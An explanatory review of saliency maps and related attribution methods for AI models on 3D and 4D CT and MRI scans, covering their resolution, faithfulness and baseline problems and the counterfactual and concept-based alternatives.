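# Explaining AI on 3D and 4D medical scans: the limits of saliency maps and the causal and concept-based alternatives

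## Volumes, moving scans and what an explanation is for

Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging is the study of why a model gave a particular output for a particular scan. Most of the models are neural networks that learn from labelled examples and return a diagnosis, a risk score or the outline of an organ without an explanation. The usual remedy is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the scan that shows how much each part of the input influenced one output. Researchers designed saliency maps for 2D images but now apply them widely to CT and MRI, where the input is a 3D image or sometimes a series of 3D images taken over time.

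### What a scan contains

A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of numbers, one for each voxel, or 3D pixel. Radiologists usually read it as a stack of slices. CT values measure density on a fixed scale, in Hounsfield units. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) places fat inside a lung nodule at −40 to −120 units and calcification above 175. MRI has no such fixed scale, and its values shift with the scanner and its settings, so researchers normally rescale them before training a model.

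A chest CT of 512 × 512 pixels and 300 slices has about 79 million voxels. If each voxel measures 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 mm, a nodule 6 mm across fills roughly 230 of them, or three in every million. MRI volumes tend to be smaller. The network in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) took brain scans of 160 × 240 × 256 voxels, just under 10 million in total. Voxels are also not always cubes. *Medical Slice Transformer* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2024) resampled breast MRI to voxels of 0.7 × 0.7 × 3 mm, so a 6 mm lesion spans eight or nine pixels within a slice but only about two slices.

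A time-resolved scan can be 2D plus time, like an ordinary ultrasound video of the heart, or 4D, when a volume is recorded repeatedly. At the CT size above, a 4D scan with 25 time points has nearly two billion values. The time axis can also follow a contrast agent rather than a heartbeat. In breast MRI, radiologists scan once before they inject the agent and several times afterwards, because tumours take it up and release it differently from healthy tissue. The breast data that Müller-Franzes and colleagues used typically had four volumes after the injection. They gave their model only the difference between the volume before the injection and the first one after it. This saves a lot of memory, but the model never receives the later time points, so no explanation of its output can refer to them.

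### How a model takes a scan in

The standard design is the convolutional neural network, which *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (Dinsdale, Bluemke and colleagues, 2021) describes layer by layer. Small filters slide across the image, and each produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. A simple non-linear step follows, often one that sets negative values to zero. Pooling then shrinks the feature maps by replacing each small region with a single value. The maps become more abstract with depth, from edges and simple textures in the early layers to parts of objects in the deeper ones. Fully connected layers at the end turn the last feature maps into an output. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the labelled examples.

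Applying such a network to a volume one slice at a time takes the least computation. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that works this way, on 3,929 single slices of brain MRI from 110 patients. A slice fits easily in memory, and the network can start from weights already trained on photographs. This helps because medical datasets are small. Dinsdale and colleagues compare the 369 patients in a well-known brain tumour dataset with the 1.28 million training pictures in ImageNet, the standard photograph collection. But working slice by slice loses anything that runs across slices. For example, a blood vessel cut crosswise is a round spot that looks much like a nodule unless one also checks the slices above and below.

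A 3D convolutional network processes the whole volume with filters that extend in all three directions. It needs more memory and data. Tinauer and colleagues began with a published 3D design of 42 million weights, judged it prone to overfitting on their 1,980 scans, and cut it to 0.3 million weights. Full-size CT volumes exceed the memory of current graphics processors, as Müller-Franzes and colleagues point out, so researchers shrink them first. Halving the resolution along every axis leaves the 6 mm nodule with about 29 voxels. Researchers can instead cut the volume into patches and reassemble the results, as *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) does for brain tumours.

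A hybrid of these approaches uses a 2D network to summarise each slice and a transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each item in a set, to combine the summaries. *Medical Transformer* (2021) applies this to brain MRI, taking slices along several planes and adding signals that mark each slice's position and plane. Müller-Franzes and colleagues summarise the slices with DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs. Their model's area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on breast MRI, 0.95 on chest CT and 0.85 on knee MRI. A 3D convolutional network scored 0.91, 0.92 and 0.69, though the chest difference could be chance (P = 0.13). When they replaced DINOv2 with an ordinary pretrained 2D network, the chest AUC fell to 0.92, so the pretraining may explain that gain better than the transformer does. Surprisingly, the model did as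 well without information about slice order as with it.

### Why the saliency map became the default

Much of Grad-CAM's appeal is convenience. An earlier method, class activation mapping, worked only on networks of one particular form, so researchers had to rebuild and retrain other models before they could explain them. On photographs, this raised the error rate by about three percentage points. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed that requirement. The method weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. It gives a post-hoc explanation, one computed after training, and works on a wide range of convolutional networks without redesign or retraining. It needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Covering up patches of the picture one at a time gave similar maps in the paper's examples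 but took many times as much computation.

Radiology researchers adopted saliency maps largely unchanged. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, call them the most widely used explanation in the specialty. *Auditing Sybil* (2026), which examines a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT, describes earlier work as mostly applying standard techniques directly, with little tailored to 3D scans. Evaluation of these explanations lagged behind their use. Aktas and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology up to January 2021, which found that 179 included some explanation and one of those formally measured its quality. Fotopoulos et al. (2026), who surveyed 371 studies of explainable AI in cancer imaging, still found more emphasis on visualisation than on quantitative assessment.

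Saliency maps are also useful for exposing shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. The well-known cases come from 2D chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to test whether pneumonia models worked outside the hospitals where they were trained. Aktas and colleagues list shortcuts that such models have relied on, including traces of the hospital and of portable X-ray machines. Models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, have relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it.

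Tinauer and colleagues found a case in true 3D data. They trained networks to separate patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on MRI. Accuracy was about 71% on whole-head scans and 82% after skull-stripping, a routine step in which software deletes everything outside the brain. Saliency maps put most of the relevance at the edge of the tissue, where the software had cut. The researchers then reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter, and trained new networks. On skull-stripped scans, the new networks were still 78% to 82% accurate.

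The experiment shows that outline and shape are enough for that accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the original network ignored texture, because the black-and-white networks were new and their maps correlated only moderately with the original's (0.51 to 0.58). Without the maps, nobody would have known to ask whether relying on the outline is a shortcut. The answer is debatable, since Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues themselves describe the networks as steered towards volume, a well-established marker.

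### Where, what, and what would have changed the answer

Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's output may want to know where in the scan the evidence was, what the evidence was, or what change would have led to a different output. Even in a very simple case, answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

Suppose a radiologist finds a solid 6 mm lung nodule by chance on a chest CT. A model predicts a high risk of cancer, and the saliency map highlights the nodule. This location is useful to know, since the map could have highlighted a rib or the edge of the image instead.

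A saliency map that highlights a nodule does not show which of its properties the model used. Masci and colleagues review the properties that affect the risk of malignancy. Reported rates of malignancy run from 0 to 1% for nodules under 5 mm and from 6 to 28% for those between 5 and 10 mm. Spiculated (spiky) margins raise the risk, while fat or central calcification usually indicates a benign nodule. All of these properties occupy the same roughly 230 voxels, so a model that reacted to spiky margins and one that reacted to brightness could produce the same highlighted area. Masci and colleagues rank growth above every other property, but detecting it requires a second scan. When a 6 mm nodule doubles in volume, its diameter increases to about 7.6 mm.

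A doctor has good reason to ask what would have changed the model's answer, such as whether its score would have dropped for a nodule of 5 mm or one with smooth edges. The size matters because, under the 2017 guidelines of the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest radiology specialists, a low-risk adult with a single solid nodule below 6 mm needs no routine follow-up, while one with a nodule of 6 to 8 mm should have another CT after 6 to 12 months. The recent review *Pulmonary nodules* still lists the same rule in its guideline table. The warm patch on the saliency map doesn't show whether either change would have lowered the score. Some saliency methods do alter the scan and record the effect, but they usually blank out a region, which tests whether the region mattered and reveals little about how the model would have scored a different nodule in the same place.

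Kelly and colleagues make much the same distinction between finding the features that support a prediction and finding a change that would reverse it. To find such a change, researchers use a counterfactual scan, an altered version of the patient's own scan that produces a different output. To identify the supporting features, they use concepts, which are properties that clinicians name, such as spiculation.

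### Three ways for a map to be good

A saliency map can be right about location in more than one sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines two properties of explanations for language models that also apply to imaging. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, here a clinician. Medical studies often report a third property, localisation, which is how well the map overlaps a lesion or organ that experts have outlined. One common test, the pointing game, counts a hit when the map's highest-valued point falls inside the outline.

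To see how far these can separate, suppose a lung cancer model has learned a faint pattern at the edge of the picture that gives away which hospital's scanner took it, and uses nothing else. The patient has an outlined nodule and, elsewhere in the lung, emphysema, which Masci and colleagues list as an independent risk factor for lung cancer. Different saliency methods might then give any of these maps:

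| What the map marks | Faithful | Plausible | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge of the picture | Yes | No | No |
| The emphysema | No | Yes | No |
| A peak inside the nodule, with the rest scattered over ribs and table | No | No | Yes, by the pointing game |
| The nodule, cleanly | No | Yes | Yes |

A saliency map that cleanly highlights the nodule can be dangerous because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Aktas and colleagues observe that nobody can tell a plausible but unfaithful map from a faithful one by inspection, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst case where decisions carry serious consequences. A clinician's approval therefore cannot settle whether a map is faithful. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* applies Grad-CAM to 3D patches to assess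 whether the model's decisions rest on clinically plausible regions, but a plausible map would establish that only if someone had first shown the map to be faithful.

A low localisation score is just as hard to interpret. Müller-Franzes and colleagues had a radiologist judge 50 maps that their slice-and-transformer model produced when detecting meniscus tears on knee MRI. The maps marked the right slices in 47 cases and the core of the tear in 3, yet the model's AUC was 0.85. The model may have used signs around the tear, or the maps may have shown incorrectly what it used. A localisation score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

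### Causes of the output and causes of the disease

Many of the proposed alternatives to saliency maps are called "causal", but researchers use that word both for what produced the model's output and for what produced the patient's illness. Kelly and colleagues use it in the first sense, treating the classifier as a causal system in which the pixels are the causes and the predicted class is the effect. Anyone with access to the model can intervene on it by changing some pixels and running it again. The altered image does not have to be medically realistic, because an audit should reveal faults such as a prediction that flips from healthy to diseased after a small change that looks nothing like a tumour.

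*Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (2025) starts from the question of how a patient's disease would have progressed under treatment A instead of treatment B. To answer it, researchers need assumptions about how disease, treatment and anatomy affect one another and the scan, because experiments on a classifier can't settle it. They write these assumptions down as a structural causal model, a set of equations that states which variables cause which. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, apply the same reasoning to training data. A disease affects how a scan looks, whereas an expert draws the outline of a tumour from the scan, so a label can be either a cause or an effect of the image. They argue that the direction of causation affects which training strategies make sense.

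*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) describes the matching difference in purpose. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts, while a scientist trusts it enough to learn about the world from it, which should happen only after several rounds of auditing. The purpose can also change how much credit an explanation gives each feature. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues studied Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the input features. For example, a model might use only the size of a nodule, in patients whose larger nodules also tend to be spiky. One way of computing the values breaks the link between size and spikiness and gives spikiness no credit, which is true to the model, while another preserves the link and gives spikiness a share, which is true to the data.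 Chen and colleagues hold that neither is correct in general and that the choice depends on the application.

Ordinary saliency maps do not answer causal questions about disease either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classes all gradient-based methods as measures of association that become causal only under assumptions researchers rarely state, and names confusing association with causation as a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields. Erasing the chest drain from the X-ray may well lower a model's score for a collapsed lung, even though removing the drain from the patient would not reinflate the lung.

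## How saliency maps are computed on a volume, and where they lose detail

Most saliency methods start from the model's score for one class, before scores are converted into probabilities. They differ in how they spread that score, or its sensitivity, over the scan. In the formulas below, $x$ is the scan, $x_i$ is the value of voxel $i$, and $S_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$, such as "cancer". Adding depth hardly changes the formulas, because $i$ runs over slices as well as rows and columns. The difficulties come from the number of voxels and from the network's internal maps, which are coarse compared with a small lesion.

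In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) counted the explanation methods used in 32 studies of volumetric scans. Twenty-one used Grad-CAM or a closely related method, five used layer-wise relevance propagation, four used Integrated Gradients or plain gradients, and two used Shapley values.

### Input gradients

The simplest map is the gradient of the score with respect to each voxel:

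$$G_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give a gradient for every voxel, so the map is as detailed as the model's input. A large gradient means that a slight change in brightness at that voxel would change the score a lot, not that the voxel contributed a lot to the score. Gradients show which change in the voxels would alter the outcome most, but not what speaks for Alzheimer's disease in a particular patient, a distinction that Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) draw in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*.

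Gradients can also vanish where the evidence is strongest, a problem called saturation that affects both 2D images and volumes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a one-input network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Similarly, a lesion can be so obvious that making it slightly brighter no longer changes the score, so it appears dark on the map.

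Plain gradient maps tend to look noisy. A variant called guided backpropagation sharpens them by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same map for both classes in a photograph of a cat and a dog.

### Grad-CAM and the size of its cells

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. Let $A^k_{hwd}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at height $h$, width $w$ and depth $d$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in each feature map. The method first computes how sensitive the score is to every cell, then averages those gradients into one weight per feature map:

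$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{h,w,d}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{hwd}}$$

It adds up the feature maps using these weights and sets negative results to zero:

$$L_{hwd} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{hwd}\Big)$$

The sum runs over two dimensions for a flat image and three for a volume. Finally, software enlarges the small map $L$ to the size of the scan by interpolating between its cells. *Interpreting deep learning models for glioma survival classification* (Osadebey, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied these steps to a network that sorts brain tumour patients into short, medium and long survivors, and enlarged the map to 240 × 240 × 90 voxels.

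Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because negative regions in a photograph probably belong to other objects. *Visual Explanations From Deep 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka, 2018) uses the absolute value instead, so its maps show regions that lower the Alzheimer's score in the same colours as regions that raise it.

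The main loss is resolution. If the input is a cube of 128 voxels per side and the network halves each side four times, the last feature maps measure 8 × 8 × 8, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 voxels. At 1 mm per voxel, that is about 4.1 cubic centimetres, as Bhati and colleagues also calculate. A round nodule 6 mm across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic centimetres, some 36 times less. On a flat image with the same pixel size, a cell covers 256 square millimetres and the nodule's cross-section about 28, a ratio of only 9. Each added dimension makes the loss worse. Interpolation smooths the edges of the enlarged map, which can make it look more precise than it is.

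Real networks can be even coarser. Yang and colleagues trained two 3D networks on brain MRI scans of 110 × 110 × 110 voxels. The last convolutional layer had 14 × 14 × 14 cells in one network and 3 × 3 × 3 in the other. The second network therefore had only 27 cells for the entire head, each covering about 49,000 voxels, and they judged that its map provided barely any information.

One remedy is to use an earlier layer, whose feature maps are larger. When Yang and colleagues did this, they got a 55 × 55 × 55 grid and a sharper map that matched the cortex and the fluid-filled ventricles more accurately. They warned against relying on it too much, because later layers can change what an earlier layer detected before it reaches the output. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM becomes less specific to the class in shallower layers. *Biomarker Investigation using Multiple Brain Measures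 from MRI through XAI* (2023) averages the maps of several layers as a compromise. FullGrad, which adds up contributions from all layers, also gives finer maps, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that it needs more computation and memory than Grad-CAM, which is a drawback on volumes.

Class activation mapping, the older method that requires a redesigned network, doesn't help with resolution and can reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt one of their networks for it, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.64, though they had scans from only 103 people.

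### When averaging moves the heat to another organ

Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong place, because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map before multiplying it by the feature values. For example, a feature map might have two cells, one over the lung and one over the heart. The feature value is 2 in the lung and 10 in the heart, but the score depends only on the lung cell, with a gradient of 4 at the lung and 0 at the heart. The average gradient is 2, so Grad-CAM gives the lung 2 × 2 = 4 and the heart 2 × 10 = 20, although the heart had no effect on the score.

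HiResCAM, introduced in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), skips the averaging and multiplies cell by cell:

$$H_{hwd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{hwd}}\,A^k_{hwd}$$

In the example, it gives the lung 8 and the heart 0. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) saw the same kind of error in a network they trained on a dataset of 36,316 chest CT scans. For some lung abnormalities, including ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung), Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or body wall while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. They suspect the network had a feature for "light grey", which is stronger in the heart than in any hazy piece of lung. For other abnormalities, such as honeycombing, the two maps looked similar.

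Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks the locations their network used, so they treat Grad-CAM as wrong wherever the two disagree. The proof holds only when the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, optionally followed by an average over slices. With several layers after the last convolution, multiplying by the gradient gives only an approximation. HiResCAM also works on the same coarse cells as Grad-CAM, so it corrects the location without adding detail. Grad-CAM's averaging error also occurs in 2D images, and the original paper demonstrated it mainly on photographs, but averaging over a volume mixes together more unrelated anatomy.

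### Integrated Gradients and the absent voxel

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. Instead of taking the gradient only at the patient's scan, the method takes it at many points on a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a scan meant to contain no evidence, to the real scan $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

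In their one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input a credit of 1, the full change in output. In general, the values over all voxels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and researchers can check whether they used enough by comparing the total with this difference. A volume doesn't inherently need more steps than a 2D image, but each step takes longer. The map keeps the full resolution of the input.

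The difficulty is choosing the baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image. They advise checking that the model's score for the baseline is near zero and that the baseline conveys no signal. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called the choice an open research question, and the choice is harder for medical scans.

Black on a CT scan normally means air, at about −1,000 Hounsfield units. Air has diagnostic meaning, so an all-air scan is not obviously a neutral baseline. Emphysema, for example, destroys lung tissue and leaves pockets with values close to that of air. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then nearly zero in the voxels that show the disease, and the map can leave them blank. A model that detects emphysema might also give the all-air baseline a high score. A water baseline, at 0 units, would restore some credit to the dark pockets but take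 it away from fluid and soft tissue, which are close to 0. An average of healthy scans is more realistic, but every patient's normal anatomy differs from the average and receives credit for the difference.

The scans along the path are also unrealistic. Halfway between air and the patient's scan, muscle at 40 units becomes −480, a density that muscle never has. The model's gradients on these scans may have little to do with how it handles real ones.

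Because MRI has no fixed scale, zero can mean different things. In a raw scan it can mean no signal, but if researchers rescale each scan so that its average is zero, a baseline of zeros represents uniform, average tissue. Fluid is dark on T1-weighted scans, a common type of brain MRI, so a black baseline results in low saliency for enlarged ventricles, a typical sign of Alzheimer's disease.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that attributions stay the same when the input, the baseline and the model are all rescaled together, as when a model is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Problems arise when the scanner changes but the model and the baseline do not, because the same baseline value then represents a different tissue. Researchers who publish these maps should at least report the baseline, and ideally repeat the analysis with a second one.

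### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a method that hands the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied. One common version is:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k} + \varepsilon}\,R_k$$

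Here $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the later layer, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the earlier layer, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a unit has relevance 6 and received inputs of 3 and 1, the units that supplied them get about 4.5 and 1.5. The total relevance stays almost constant from layer to layer, so the voxel values roughly add up to the score.

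The method traces relevance back to individual voxels, so its map has the same resolution as the input without being enlarged. This is its main advantage over Grad-CAM on volumes. Böhle and colleagues applied it to a 3D network that separated patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 88% accuracy. Pooling had shrunk each axis 12-fold before the network's last convolutional layer, so each Grad-CAM cell would have covered at least 1,728 voxels of 1 cubic millimetre. Bhati and colleagues caution that a map with voxel-sized detail isn't necessarily accurate to the voxel.

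The result depends on the rule for dividing relevance. Böhle and colleagues used one that separates positive from negative inputs:

$$R_{ij} = R_j\left[(1+\beta)\,\frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'j}} - \beta\,\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} n_{i'j}}\right]$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the relevance that unit $i$ gets back from unit $j$ in the next layer. The terms $p_{ij}$ and $n_{ij}$ are the positive and negative inputs from $i$ to $j$, and the sums run over all units that feed $j$. With $\beta = 0$, a relevance of 6 goes entirely to the positive inputs. With $\beta = 1$, the positive inputs get 12 and the negative ones −6, which still adds up to 6. Higher values of $\beta$ give sparser, cleaner-looking maps, but Böhle and colleagues warn that these may lose small diseased structures, such as early lesions, because the healthy tissue around them counts against them. They therefore concentrated on $\beta = 0$.

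Sundararajan and colleagues' more basic objection is that two networks can return identical outputs for every input and still get different relevance maps, because the rules depend on how the network is wired. Their own method avoids this because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. The objection is strong if the map is supposed to explain the model's behaviour, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how one particular network reached its result.

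### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion involves no gradients. A researcher covers one patch of the scan, runs the model again and records how much the output changes:

$$O_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x^{(p)})$$

In $x^{(p)}$, a filler value replaces patch $p$. Choosing this value again requires deciding what an absent voxel looks like, which raises all the same problems as choosing a baseline. For example, a cube of air in the middle of the liver could resemble an abscess, so it can add evidence instead of only removing it. Occlusion does avoid saturation in the simple case above, because it makes a large change instead of a tiny one.

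The number of model runs occlusion needs grows quickly with each dimension. With patches 8 voxels wide, a 128 × 128 image has 16 × 16 = 256 patches and needs 256 runs, while a 128 × 128 × 128 volume needs 4,096. If the scan has 20 time points and the researcher tests each one separately, it needs 81,920. At half a second per run, 4,096 runs take 34 minutes and 81,920 take more than 11 hours to explain one scan. Covering the same patch at all 20 time points at once reduces the number to 4,096 but doesn't show which time points mattered.

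Smaller patches would show more detail, but halving the patch width multiplies the number of runs by four on a flat image and by eight on a volume. Even a cube 8 voxels wide has a volume of about half a cubic centimetre, four or five times that of the 6 mm nodule. An earlier approach that Yang and colleagues used as a comparison covers a small cube around each voxel in turn, which takes over 1.3 million runs on their scans of 110 voxels per side. Researchers are also looking for faster methods for flat images. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) compares occlusion with several single-pass methods on microscope slides of prostate tissue.

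Yang and colleagues cut the number of runs to a few hundred by covering segments instead of cubes. Software divided each brain into regions of similar tissue, at several levels from coarse to fine. This also avoided the problem of a cube straddling two tissues, where a change in output can't be attributed to either one alone. The ventricles stood out clearly in the new maps. The cortex did not, because it winds around the whole brain and the software split it into many segments, so covering one at a time left the others intact. Similarly, when either of two lesions would be enough for the diagnosis, hiding one does not change the output.

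Shapley values address this by testing patches in combination. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all patches, and let $v(T)$ be the score when only the patches in $T$ are visible and the rest hold the baseline value. The credit for patch $i$ is its average effect over all possible combinations of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|\Omega|-|T|-1)!}{|\Omega|!}\big(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big)$$

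If either of two lesions would suffice on its own, each gets half the credit. But $n$ patches have $2^n$ combinations, too many to test even for the 256 patches of the flat image, so researchers sample. One approach is to reveal the patches in a random order, record how the score changes at each step, and average over many orders. Each order takes one run per patch, so a single order on the 128-voxel cube takes 4,096 runs, as many as a complete occlusion map. With individual voxels instead of patches, it would take 2.1 million. Faster approximations such as DeepSHAP use backpropagation and a set of reference scans. Grouping voxels into organs also drastically reduces the number of features.

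Extra computation does not guarantee a more correct answer. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it sets the limit, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They consider it somewhat subjective which result to prefer. They also point out that scans with most patches missing may look nothing like the training data, which could distort the credits.

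### Attention maps

Transformers offer a map at almost no extra cost. A transformer cuts the scan into patches and, in each layer, updates every patch using a weighted mixture of all of them. The attention weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ is:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{m})}$$

The network computes the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each with $m$ numbers, from the patches. Researchers display the weights directly as a heat map.

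This formula does not include the class score $S_c$. The network computes its attention weights before the output layer separates the classes, so a chest CT model has the same attention map for "cancer" as for "pneumonia". The weights are also never negative, so a patch that counted against the diagnosis can still have a high weight. To tie the map to one class, researchers can combine attention with gradients of that class's score, which *SAIL* (2026) lists among the usual approaches for transformers.

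A patch can also affect the output through routes other than attention. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about older recurrent networks, where information also travels through memory cells. In a transformer, skip connections carry a patch's values around attention, straight to the next layer.

Resolution is a problem here too. If each patch is 16 voxels wide, the 128-voxel cube gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 patches, the same grid as in the Grad-CAM example. Patches 8 voxels wide would give 4,096, but the network needs weights for every pair of patches, and the number of pairs per layer would rise from about 262,000 to 16.8 million.

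### Which losses come from depth

Most of these weaknesses exist on flat images, and depth makes some of them much worse.

| Loss | On flat images? | Effect of adding depth | Methods that avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse cells | Yes | Cell-to-nodule ratio rises from 9 to 36 | Input gradients, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation |
| Heat in the wrong place through averaging | Yes | More anatomy enters the average | HiResCAM, for suitable networks |
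| Saturation | Yes | None | Integrated Gradients |
| Arbitrary baseline | Yes | None from depth itself, but MRI lacks a fixed scale | Input gradients, Grad-CAM |
| Too many model runs | Yes | 256 runs become 4,096, or 81,920 with time | Input gradients, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation |
| Detail that differs by direction | Rarely | Thick slices stretch every cell | None completely |
| Seams between blocks | Only on very large images | Common, because volumes exceed memory | Any method run on the whole volume at once |

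Saliency maps have uneven detail when voxels are not cubes. On breast MRI with voxels of 0.7 × 0.7 × 3 mm, a Grad-CAM cell measures about 11 × 11 × 48 mm after the network halves the resolution four times in each direction. A map that looks reasonably sharp within a slice may therefore fail to separate lesions several slices apart. Relevance propagation and input-level gradient methods limit the error across slices to the voxel's 3 mm depth.

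Seams appear in a saliency map when the volume is too large to process whole. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* computes Grad-CAM separately for blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, rescales each block's map from 0 to 1, and reassembles the maps into a volume of 182 × 218 × 182. After rescaling, the brightest spot in a block with hardly any evidence can look as bright as the tumour in the next block. Using one scale for all blocks would fix this, but each block's map would still be computed without information from outside the block.

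No saliency method can recover detail that researchers removed before the scan reached the model. Shrinking a chest CT of 512 × 512 × 300 voxels to the 128-voxel cube enlarges each voxel from 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 mm to about 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.3 mm. The 6 mm nodule then fills only about six voxels, so even a perfect voxel-level map could show little of its shape. A Grad-CAM cell on the same cube would cover about 75 cubic centimetres of the patient, more than 600 times the nodule's volume.

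## Turning a three-dimensional map into something a reader can use

A saliency map of a chest CT has as many slices as the scan, but a reader usually sees one slice at a time. If the map highlights a 6 mm nodule and the slices are 1 mm thick, the highlight appears on about six slices out of 300. A figure with three slices can easily miss the highlight, and it can't show whether highlighted patches ten slices apart belong to the same object.

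### How often explanations drop the third dimension

Bhati and colleagues made this loss the main subject of their October 2026 review. They searched for studies published between January 2018 and May 2026, read 175 reports in full and kept 32. They then sorted the studies by the step at which each one dropped a dimension:

| Category | What the model takes in | How the study shows the explanation | Studies |
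|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A flat image | Flat map | Outside the review's scope |
| P2 | A volume, cut into independent slices | Flat maps | 2 |
| P3 | A whole volume | A 3D map, shown as flat slices | 29 |
| P4 | A whole volume | A 3D map, shown as a 3D object | 1 |

Of the 30 studies whose models processed volumes, 29 showed only flat views. Three perpendicular slices or a row of slices counted as flat, while P4 required a view that preserves depth, such as a surface. Two reviewers sorted the studies independently and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). Most of the studies used Grad-CAM or a variant, so many of the maps were already coarse before they were flattened.

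These counts describe only the 32 studies, not the whole field. The reviewers rejected 74 reports for having no 3D model but kept two slice-based studies as illustrations, so the review can't show how common slice-based work is. More than half of the studies used MRI, mostly of the brain. The reviewers did not keep their complete search strings or their reasons for rejecting each report, so their search is hard to repeat. It also missed relevant studies, including those by Yang and colleagues (2018) and Tinauer and colleagues (2025), which computed saliency maps with 3D networks on brain MRI. The review did not test whether flat views lead to worse diagnoses.

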